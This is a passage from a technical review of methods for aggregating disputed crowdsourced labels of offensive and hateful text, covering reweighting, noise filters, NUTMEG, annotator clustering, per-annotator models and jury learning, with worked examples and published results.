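For hate speech, PAIR brought no clear gain on the full set of tweets. When β was between 0.10 and 0.20, the model trained on representative data had the worst calibration of the four. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the combination of the simulation's design and the rarity of hate speech, which made up 16.7% of the judgments. For example, for a tweet with p = 0.05 at β = 0.20, type A never says yes and type B says yes 25% of the time. Representative data then contains 12.5% yes answers, and the dataset with nine judgments from A contains 6.25%. The unbalanced data looks better because the test compares predictions with the original 5%, even though this data gives type B too little influence, so the result is little evidence about PAIR itself.

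Eckman and colleagues repeated the training and testing on ambiguous tweets, where p was between 0.4 and 0.6 and the simulated probabilities never reached 0 or 1. For offensive language (267 tweets), the pattern was the same as before. For hate speech (360 tweets), models trained on the adjusted and representative data seemed to perform alike, and better than those trained on the unbalanced data, on both calibration and F1. Both sets are small, and the researchers simulated each dataset only once, so chance in the simulated labels could account for part of the difference.

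The simulation also makes weighting easier than it would be in practice. It has only two types of annotator, and an annotator's type determines how much their judgments shift. This shift is the same on every tweet unless a probability reaches 0 or 1. Real group differences vary with the text, and a team has to guess which attributes matter. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the attributes used are related to the annotations. Weighting also requires population figures for those attributes. Official statistics cover age and sex, but figures are harder to find for attitudes to free speech or experience of harassment, which predicted judgments in several of the studies described earlier.

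### Random loss and selective loss

Eckman and colleagues created their imbalance by deleting three of type B's six judgments at random. The three that remained were a fair sample of B's views, so copies of them could replace the missing ones. A noise filter deletes selectively, so the judgments it keeps may no longer be typical of the group.

Suppose 80 annotators from group A and 20 from group B judge the same text, and all of them answer sincerely. Sixteen people in group A and 10 in group B call the text offensive, so the true rate is 26%. A filter then drops 4 of A's 16 "offensive" judgments and 6 of B's 10. The next table compares the result with the average result of losing the same number of judgments from each group at random.

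| | Before removal | After random loss | After the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" in group A | 20% | 20% | 15.8% (12 of 76) |
| "Offensive" in group B | 50% | 50% | 28.6% (4 of 14) |
| Overall, unweighted | 26% | 24.7% | 17.8% |
| Overall, with B's share restored to 20% | 26% | 26% | 18.3% |

Reweighting corrects the whole error when labels are lost at random, but after the filter it recovers about half a point of a drop of more than eight percentage points. The weighted data has the right proportion of group B, but the filter has removed most of the group's dissenters, so the weights mainly give more influence to members who agreed with the majority. To bring the overall rate back to 26%, the team would have to weight group B to 80% of the data, and B's own rate would still be 28.6% instead of 50%.

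Weights can also increase the error. If the filter had removed all 10 of B's "offensive" judgments, the unweighted rate would be 14.0%. Restoring B's share would lower it to 12.6%, because all of B's remaining judgments are "not offensive".

This problem does not show up in the effective sample size. In the example, the 90 remaining judgments have an effective size of 89 after weighting, which looks excellent.

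Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) found a similar failure in real surveys during the COVID-19 pandemic, described in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*. The US Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 responses in each wave. In one wave in March 2021, only 14% of respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults. Weighting raised their share to 39%, and the survey also weighted on race, age and sex. By mid-May it still overestimated the share of adults with a first vaccine dose by 14 percentage points. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited more carefully, was off by 4 points.

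The most likely explanation is that people who answered the Household Pulse survey were more often vaccinated than people of the same age, race and education who didn't answer. Bradley and colleagues suggest that political partisanship and living in a rural area may have contributed, and the survey didn't weight on either. They also calculated an effective sample size that accounts for bias as well as uneven weights, and by May it was more than 99% smaller than the number of responses.

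The survey analogy is imperfect, because nobody filtered the survey's answers for disagreement. A pollster never hears from the people who didn't respond, but the annotation team still has the judgments it removed, so it can run the before-and-after comparison described earlier. If a group's answers have barely changed, weights are a reasonable way to restore its share. If they have changed a lot, as when B's rate drops from 50% to 29%, the team should look at the deleted judgments and return the sincere ones to the data before it calculates any weights.

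Reweighting is therefore better suited to gaps in recruitment than to damage from a filter. Even then it can fail, as it did in the Household Pulse survey, if the members of a group who sign up for annotation work judge differently from those who don't.

### Whose population counts as the target

Every weight depends on the target population the team chooses, so the same judgments can produce different rates. In the example above, the text is offensive to 20% of group A and 50% of group B. If B makes up 20% of the public, weighting to the public gives the text a rate of 26%. If B makes up 40% of the platform's users, weighting to them gives 32%. If the text insults group B and the team counts only the people it insults, the rate is 50%.

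Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019), in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, recommend post-stratification as one remedy for biased labels. They define bias as a departure from an "ideal distribution", which depends on the application and may be disputed on moral grounds. Where people cannot agree on exact figures, Shah et al. suggest agreeing on a direction of change. A team could follow this advice by deciding to give more weight to labels from people who are often targets of abuse, and then reporting results for several weights.

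The public is the easiest target population to defend to outsiders, and official statistics describe it, but report writers must still choose which statistics to use. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compared one million fictitious Korean profiles with several official counts by sex, age and province. The largest possible gap in any subgroup's share was 1.81 percentage points against one count and 0.56 against another, depending on the date and on whom the count included. Differences this small would rarely change a toxicity label, but leaving out a whole group might. The 2024 census counted 1.93 million foreign residents aged 19 or over, about 4% of that age range, whom the resident register excludes. Weights based on the register would leave them out of the target population, even for comments that insult migrants.

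Weighting labels to match a platform's users makes sense if the aim is to serve the people who will see the content. However, past moderation may have affected who those users are. If abuse has driven away many members of a group, the group makes up a smaller share of users, and weights based on that share would give its members less say over what counts as abuse.

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, tested whether a pool of moderators that mirrors the public protects everyone equally. They used removal decisions by 16,221 of the people Kumar and colleagues had recruited. In each of 2,000 runs per scenario, they used raking to draw 20 moderators to match a chosen population. For each comment that any of the 20 had rated, one of those raters decided whether to remove it. They then calculated how much of the toxicity each group perceived was in the removed comments.

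The reduction was 17.5% for women and 14.9% for men with a pool matched to the US population, and 12.1% for women and 15.0% for men with a pool matched to Reddit's mostly male moderators. Black users had the smallest reduction of the four racial groups in every pool, between 10.6% and 13.5%. Lesbian, gay and bisexual users had reductions of 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for other users. Their reduction matched that of other users only when they made up about 40% of the moderators.

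Part of this pattern may come from the method. Each comment has only about five ratings, so a moderator's own toxicity rating can make up much of what counts as their group's view. Because people tend to remove what they find toxic, this would make moderators appear to protect their own group even if groups did not differ, and it would put groups with few moderators at a disadvantage. Chen and Lee found similar results when they used a model to estimate how panels would judge comments that most of their members had not rated. This reduces the problem, but the results then depend on the model's estimates. The simulation is reasonable evidence that the make-up of a pool matters, but the 40% threshold is much less certain because it rose to about 70% with a majority vote of five.

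Fairness is one reason to give the people affected more weight than their population share. Another is that they may recognise insults that others miss. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries of annotators whose labels a toxicity classifier should follow. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the training dataset implied. Their choices changed 14% of the classifications. Gordon and colleagues also propose changing the jury to suit the text, for example by giving religious groups more seats when a comment concerns religion.

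Raising a small group's influence through weights alone can make results less reliable. If a group makes up 10 of 1,000 annotators and a team raises the group's influence from 1% to 30%, the effective sample size falls to 105, and almost a third of every result depends on ten people. A team that wants affected people to have this much influence needs to recruit more of them.

It also has to decide who is affected. Leaving a comment up affects the people it insults, and taking it down affects the person who wrote it.

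### Equal outcomes for the people classified

Some research on fair labelling pursues a different goal under a similar name. Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, developed FairCrowd, which adjusts aggregated labels until two categories of items receive a given label at nearly the same rate. The gap they limit is

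|P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | Z = 0)|,

where Ŷ is the aggregated label and Z is an attribute of the item, such as the gender of the person whom a comment describes. The annotators' own backgrounds do not enter the formula.

Suppose annotators' labels mark 30% of comments about women and 20% of comments about men as toxic, and the team allows a gap of 5 percentage points. FairCrowd then raises the estimated probability required to label a comment about women toxic and lowers it for comments about men. It searches for the most accurate labels that keep the gap within the limit.

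It could do this even if every annotator were a man. Reweighting the annotators so that women count for half might instead widen the gap, if women recognise more of the insults aimed at women. The wider gap could be the better result, because comments about women may be abusive more often, and equal rates would then hide some of the abuse. Gordon and colleagues make the same distinction between how many comments a system removes from each group of users and whose judgments decide what it removes. A team that cares about both has to collect data on the backgrounds of its annotators and on the attributes of the people who wrote the texts or are mentioned in them.

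## Estimating each group's answers and each annotator's reliability together

Reweighting gives all of a group's judgments more influence, including those of members who clicked at random. MACE and the Dawid–Skene model estimate each annotator's reliability, but they assume one true label per item and so treat a minority group's shared view as error. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) is designed to avoid both problems by estimating a separate label for each group and comparing annotators only with members of their own group. Another approach keeps every judgment and trains a model to predict how each annotator would answer. Both approaches give a platform several answers for one post, so it needs a rule for turning them into a decision.

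### How NUTMEG works

NUTMEG changes one assumption of MACE. Each item i has a separate true label Tᵢₖ for each group k, and an annotator who tries gives the label of their own group. Spamming works as it does in MACE. For annotator j in group k, the probability of giving answer a is therefore

θⱼ·[a = Tᵢₖ] + (1 − θⱼ)·ξⱼ(a),

where θⱼ is the competence score and ξⱼ stands for the annotator's habits when spamming. The model starts by treating every label as equally likely for every group. A program then works backwards from the judgments to the labels, competence scores and habits that best explain them.

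In the example with eleven annotators, the eight majority-group members call each of the 20 disputed comments "not offensive" and the two minority-group members call it "offensive". If each of these ten people has a competence score of 0.9, and anyone who spams picks a label by tossing a coin, each person gives the true label 95% of the time.

With a single true label, the odds in favour of "not offensive" are (0.95/0.05)⁶, or about 47 million to one. An annotator who isn't spamming always gives the true label, so both minority-group members must have been spamming. NUTMEG estimates the minority group's label separately, and the group's two matching answers give odds of (0.95/0.05)², or 361 to one, in favour of "offensive".

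| | One true label | One label per group |
|---|---|---|
| Label for the majority group | Not offensive | Not offensive |
| Label for the minority group | Not offensive | Offensive |
| Chance that each majority-group member spammed | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that each minority-group member spammed | Almost 100% | 6% |

The minority-group members' competence score, computed over all 100 comments without smoothing, rises from 0.71 under MACE to 1 under NUTMEG. The spam annotator still gets 0, whichever group they belong to.

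This works because the two minority-group members' answers support each other. If the group had only one member, and that person used both labels equally often, the formula would fit their answers equally well at any competence score. The score therefore would not indicate whether they had read the comments.

When nobody from a group has judged an item, NUTMEG can estimate the group's answer by averaging its answers on items that the other groups labeled the same way. This method ignores the item's text. In the example, the majority group calls 70 comments "not offensive", and the minority group finds 20 of those offensive. If only the majority group has judged a comment, and called it "not offensive", the model would estimate a 29% chance that the minority group finds it offensive. It would therefore fill in "not offensive" every time, even for comments that the minority group would find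 offensive. Ivey and colleagues made this step optional and left it out of their test on real data.

### Tests on simulated annotators

Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data, where they knew the right answers. They simulated 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and received five judgments, so each annotator gave about 17 judgments on average. On "divisive" items, the two groups had opposite true labels. The researchers varied the share of divisive items from 0 to 100% and the average rate of spamming from 0 to 25%. They compared NUTMEG with majority voting, Dawid–Skene, MACE and two other models that estimate one true label per item, Learning from Crowds and Bayesian Classifier Combination.

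All six methods recovered the majority group's labels well. The five methods other than NUTMEG did worse on the minority group's labels as the share of divisive items grew, which is unavoidable for a method that gives both groups the same label. NUTMEG recovered most of the minority group's labels at every level of disagreement, though not as many as for the majority group. Raising the spamming rate from 0 to 25% lowered its accuracy for the minority group by about 4% on average.

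NUTMEG's competence scores correlated with annotators' true competence at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The simulation favours NUTMEG because members of each group always shared one true label for each item, as NUTMEG assumes, and because the averages include runs in which the groups disagreed on most or all items. Data from real annotators with known spam labels would be a harder test. DICES-350 has both spam labels and demographics, but Ivey and colleagues did not use it.

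When the groups rarely disagreed, NUTMEG also overestimated how often they did. Disagreement is probably usually rare in practice, since most datasets contain many items that nobody disputes. As a result, a careless label from one member of a small group could enter the training data as the whole group's view.

In a second simulation, 20% of items were divisive and annotators spammed 10% of the time. With five judgments per item, NUTMEG recovered 92% of the minority group's labels when that group made up 30% of annotators. The same accuracy would have taken more than 15 judgments per item when the group made up 10%.

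The 92% is less impressive than it looks, because the groups agreed on 80% of the items, so copying the majority group's true labels would have been right 80% of the time. Most of NUTMEG's remaining error probably came from items that no member of the minority group had judged. With five random judgments per item, about 17% of items get none from a group that makes up 30% of annotators. If one member's judgment is right 95% of the time, and copying is right for 80% of the items the group didn't judge, the expected accuracy is 0.83 × 95% + 0.17 × 80%, or just over 92%.

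When a group makes up 10% of annotators and judgments are assigned at random, 59% of items with five judgments each have none from that group, as do 21% of items with fifteen. Adding ten random judgments to an item adds only one from the group on average. Assigning two of its members to every item would require far fewer judgments and ensure that the group covers every item. Ivey and colleagues likewise advise teams to make sure that each group covers enough items instead of just collecting more judgments.

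### Predictions from real labels

Ivey and colleagues then tested whether NUTMEG's labels make better training data, using the POPQUORN ratings of offensive comments and polite emails. They reduced the five-point ratings to two labels and ran NUTMEG separately for gender, age, race and education. They trained ModernBERT, a pretrained language model, on the resulting labels, with one output layer per group. They then tested the model on judgments by annotators who had not contributed to the training data, measuring the Jensen–Shannon divergence between its predicted probabilities and the labels each group gave. The divergence is 0 when the two match.

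For politeness, the model trained on NUTMEG's labels matched the groups' answers better than models trained on majority-vote labels, MACE labels or all the individual judgments. For offensiveness, the models did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues think this suggests that the groups did not differ systematically in what they found offensive. Maurer and colleagues' reanalysis of the same ratings also suggests this.

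The politeness result does not show that the competence scores helped. The majority-vote and MACE models had one output for everyone, while the NUTMEG model had one for each group. A plain majority vote within each group would also have given every group its own labels, but Ivey and colleagues did not include that comparison. There may have been little spam to find, because POPQUORN's creators had already checked their annotators with MACE. Ivey and colleagues also left out any group that gave 5% or less of the judgments, so they did not test the method on the smallest minority groups.

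### Dissent within a group

NUTMEG allows groups to differ but still gives each group a single answer, so it counts a member's sincere disagreement with the rest of their group as "spam". In an earlier example, 6 of 10 minority-group members found a comment offensive. With competence scores of 0.9, NUTMEG would put the odds at 361 to one that the group's label is "offensive" and treat the other four judgments as spam. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that real groups vary internally, and they acknowledge using "spam" for any departure from the group's label, deliberate or not.

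Grouping people by the wrong attribute causes the same problem. Suppose the team in the eleven-annotator example records only gender, and the ten careful annotators are five men and five women, with one minority-group member in each group of five. NUTMEG then infers the majority group's view for both men and women. It gives the two minority-group members a competence score of 0.71 each, the same as MACE did.

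This would probably happen often, because Wang and colleagues found that sharing a demographic group barely raised agreement between annotators. Most disagreement therefore remains within groups, where NUTMEG treats it as spam. Using narrower groups, such as Black women aged 18 to 24, might reduce disagreement within groups, but few items would then have even two judgments from the same group. A low competence score from NUTMEG is a reason to review an annotator's work, but not enough to justify removing them.

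### Grouping annotators by how they label

A team without useful demographic data can group annotators by their labels instead. Ivey and colleagues suggest combining such groups with NUTMEG but did not test it. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, tested one way of forming them:

1. For each pair of annotators, find the items that both judged and calculate their agreement, usually with Cohen's kappa.
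2. Convert agreement into a distance, 1 − κ.
3. Use a standard algorithm, k-means, to sort annotators who are close together into clusters.
4. Take a majority vote within each cluster, so that each item can have a label from every cluster.

They used three clusters in most cases, based on the smallest number of judgments that any item had.

Their 40 datasets cover sentiment, emotion and hate speech, mostly in African languages. They clustered the annotators in 15 of these and treated each annotator as a separate cluster in the rest. On those 15, they used three model designs to compare training on the clusters' labels with training on each annotator's labels. With every design, clustering gave the higher macro-F1 on 11 of the 15 datasets.

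Belay and colleagues attribute much of this to uneven workloads. In the Nigerian Pidgin sentiment data, one of the eleven annotators labelled 46% of the tweets and another labelled 4%, so some individual models had little training data. The combined score was 24.0 out of 100 with a separate model for each annotator and 51.4 with three clusters.

That gain is misleadingly large because the individual models had apparently learned almost nothing. About 55% of the Pidgin tweets are negative, so a model that labeled every tweet negative would have an F1 of 71.0 on that label and 0 on the other two, averaging 23.7. The model trained on majority-vote labels did no better, at 23.5. Better training might have narrowed the gap without any clustering.

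Belay and colleagues also scored all their models by how well the final prediction matched the majority label. Their results show that clustering can help predict the majority's answer, but not that it preserves minority opinions. With three clusters and a final vote, two clusters can always overrule the third.

Clustering also requires annotators who share items. In the data from Kumar and colleagues, someone who rated 20 comments, each with four other people, shares a comment with at most 80 of the other 17,279 annotators. More than 99% of pairs have no comments in common, so a team could not calculate kappa for them. Belay and colleagues leave the problem of annotators with no shared items to future research.

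Spam annotators can form a cluster too. Suppose one person runs five accounts that flag every comment containing a swearword and no others. The accounts always agree, so k-means is likely to put them in the same cluster. If the team gives NUTMEG this cluster as a group, the group's "true" label becomes whatever label the accounts gave, and all five get high competence scores. MACE would compare them with all the other annotators and probably score them lower.

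Clustering groups annotators who agree with each other, so agreement within a cluster does not show that they worked carefully. A team can check each cluster with evidence that does not depend on agreement, such as attention checks, working times or written reasons. It should also test whether different halves of the items produce similar clusters, since k-means returns the requested number of clusters even if no real groups exist.

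### Keeping every judgment and predicting each annotator

Models that predict each annotator's answers don't require anyone to choose groups. In Davani and colleagues' 2022 design, a shared language model converts the text into an embedding, and a separate output layer for each annotator predicts that person's label from it. Each output layer learns only from its own annotator's labels, while the shared model learns from everyone's. Training uses these individual labels rather than a majority vote, so dissenting labels stay in the data.

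This design is weak because most crowdworkers judge few items. The hate speech training set that Zhang and Çöltekin used contained about ten judgments per annotator. The F1 score of their model with separate layers had a standard deviation of 0.074 across training runs, compared with 0.018 for the model they proposed.

Some of the researchers who had tested entropy and silhouette filters later developed a method that needs less data per person. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks*, call it AART, for Annotator Aware Representations for Texts. It learns a vector f(a) for each annotator and adds it to the embedding of the text, e(x):

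g(x, a) = e(x) + f(a).

One output layer, shared by all annotators, then predicts the label from g. Training penalises large annotator vectors, which stops the model from fitting a few labels too closely. An optional term moves two annotators' vectors closer when the annotators gave the same text the same label, and farther apart when they gave it different labels.

AART was tested on offensive tweets labeled by 819 annotators, possibly ironic social media posts labeled by 74, and tweets from a study of racial bias in toxicity labels, labeled by 334. On the offensive tweets, the average F1 per annotator was 69.7 for AART, 66.8 for a model trained on majority labels and 61.9 for one with separate layers.

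They also measured how much less accurately each model predicted some annotators than others. They separately compared the quarter of annotators who matched the majority least often, and the quarter who had judged the fewest items, with everyone else. The first group often hold minority opinions but can belong to any demographic group.

| Annotators compared with the rest | Dataset | Majority-label model | Separate layers | AART |
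|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest from the majority | Offensive tweets | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | Irony | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| | Racial bias study | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Fewest judgments | Offensive tweets | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| | Irony | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | Racial bias study | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Predicting individual annotators' judgments clearly reduced the gap for dissenters on two of the three datasets. AART reduced it no more than separate layers did, but it did better with annotators who had judged few items.

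A model can show a smaller gap without having learned sincere dissent, because someone who always answers "not offensive" may often differ from the majority and is also the easiest kind of annotator to predict. Mokhberian and colleagues added artificial annotators who always contradicted the majority, and AART placed their vectors apart from those of artificial annotators who always agreed with it. A vandal who contradicted the majority on purpose would presumably look the same. The researchers acknowledge that AART does not separate label noise from natural disagreement, and warn that a coordinated malicious group could gain influence over the model.

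Adding the annotator's vector to the text also limits what AART can learn. If the output layer is a single linear one with weights W, as the description of the method suggests, its scores are

W(e(x) + f(a)) = We(x) + Wf(a),

plus a constant. The annotator's part, Wf(a), is the same for every text. The model can therefore learn that someone is stricter than average, but not that they are stricter about one subject and more lenient about another. AART would average out opposite tendencies like those of the conservatives in Sap and colleagues' study. Separate layers could represent both, given enough judgments from each person.

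Some newer systems give a large language model an annotator's past labels and ask it to predict the next one. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, describe a competition in which teams predicted individual judgments of sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and logical inference. One team put as many of each annotator's earlier labels into the prompt as would fit. Another team used ten examples per annotator, and Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, report that this predicted individual labels effectively.

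These systems have the same difficulty with noise. The competition's logical-inference data came from the first round of VariErr, before the annotators reviewed their labels. To get a perfect score, a system would have to reproduce even the labels that the annotators later withdrew.

### Turning several answers into one decision

A platform usually has to either keep a post or remove it, even when its model predicts several answers. Gordon and colleagues designed their system, the one described earlier that lets moderators choose juries of annotators, to make the step from several answers to one decision explicit.

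1. The platform decides how many seats on a jury go to people with particular characteristics, such as six women and six men.
2. The system fills the seats with annotators from the dataset, drawn at random from those who qualify.
3. A model predicts how each juror would rate the post, based on the text, the juror's past ratings and the juror's demographic groups.
4. The system averages the predicted ratings, repeats the process with 100 juries and takes the median of their averages.

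The jury model was trained on the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues, which run from 0 to 4. A standard model that made one prediction per comment missed individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury model whose only information about annotators was their groups missed by 0.81, and the full version missed by 0.61. Less than a third of the improvement therefore came from group membership.

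The full jury model reduced error most for Black annotators, from an average of 1.12 points with the standard model to 0.65. For Asian, Hispanic and white annotators, it reduced the average error from between 0.83 and 0.87 to between 0.57 and 0.62. These results are stronger evidence for protecting a minority group's answers than AART's, because they compare demographic groups directly. However, all the models learned from the labels as given, so a careless annotator could still serve on a jury.

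Because the system draws individual people, two juries with the same demographic make-up can disagree. The system reports how many of the 100 juries reached each verdict, so the platform can see when members of a group are divided. It then takes the median to produce a single outcome.

The decision rule can matter as much as how the seats are allocated. An example is the earlier text that offended 20% of group A and 50% of group B, assuming the model predicts everyone's judgment correctly.

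| Seats for group B, out of 12 | Average share who object | Remove if more than half object | Remove if at least 30% object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | 35% | Keep | Remove |
| 12 | 50% | Tie | Remove |

Even filling every seat from group B would produce only a tie on average under a majority rule, but under a 30% rule, going from two seats to six changes the outcome. Chen and Lee found a similar obstacle in their simulations of moderation. When five moderators decided by majority vote, Black respondents remained less protected than white respondents until about 60% of the moderators were Black, though this figure depends on a model's estimates of missing judgments.

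The platform also has to choose what to ask the jury. Chen and Lee found that women and Asian respondents wanted more comments removed than their comparison groups did, but did not rate the same comments as more toxic. A jury that predicts toxicity ratings would miss this difference, so a platform that wants to represent views on removal should collect judgments about removal.

Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025) worked on the prediction step in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*. Their model, DEM-MoE, contains several small networks called experts and selects two or three of them for each prediction, based on the text, the annotator and the annotator's demographics. They compared DEM-MoE with jury learning and four other models on five datasets. On the toxicity ratings from Kumar and colleagues, DEM-MoE had the lowest error for every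 demographic group, while jury learning did much worse than it did on the other datasets. On a set of chatbot safety ratings where demographics predicted little, a language model given written descriptions of the annotators did best.

The toxicity data also had the smallest overlap between training and testing annotators, at 40%, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. DEM-MoE's advantage there could mean that using demographics helps with annotators it did not see in training, contrary to what Orlikowski and colleagues found in 2025. The average error doesn't show whether this is the case, because it combines new and familiar annotators. A platform choosing between the models should test them on its own data and report the error for each group.

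*Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) reports that human disagreement about a comment was almost unrelated to the risk of a damaging moderation decision. Sending posts that split the jury to human moderators, instead of forcing a verdict, may therefore be a poor way to find the most damaging mistakes. A split jury is still a good reason to seek more opinions, particularly from the people a post concerns.

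A platform could also use a jury to get the verdict it wants. Gordon and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately leave out a relevant group, and recommend that organisations publish the make-up of their juries, but this would not expose every kind of manipulation. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) describes a chatbot safety experiment that kept the make-up of the panels and the number of judgments per person and per item fixed, but used people's histories to choose who judged which item. This raised the share of new items that the trained model flagged as unsafe in all four comparisons, although some of the increases were not clearly distinguishable from chance. Organisations would therefore also need to disclose how they assigned items to annotators.
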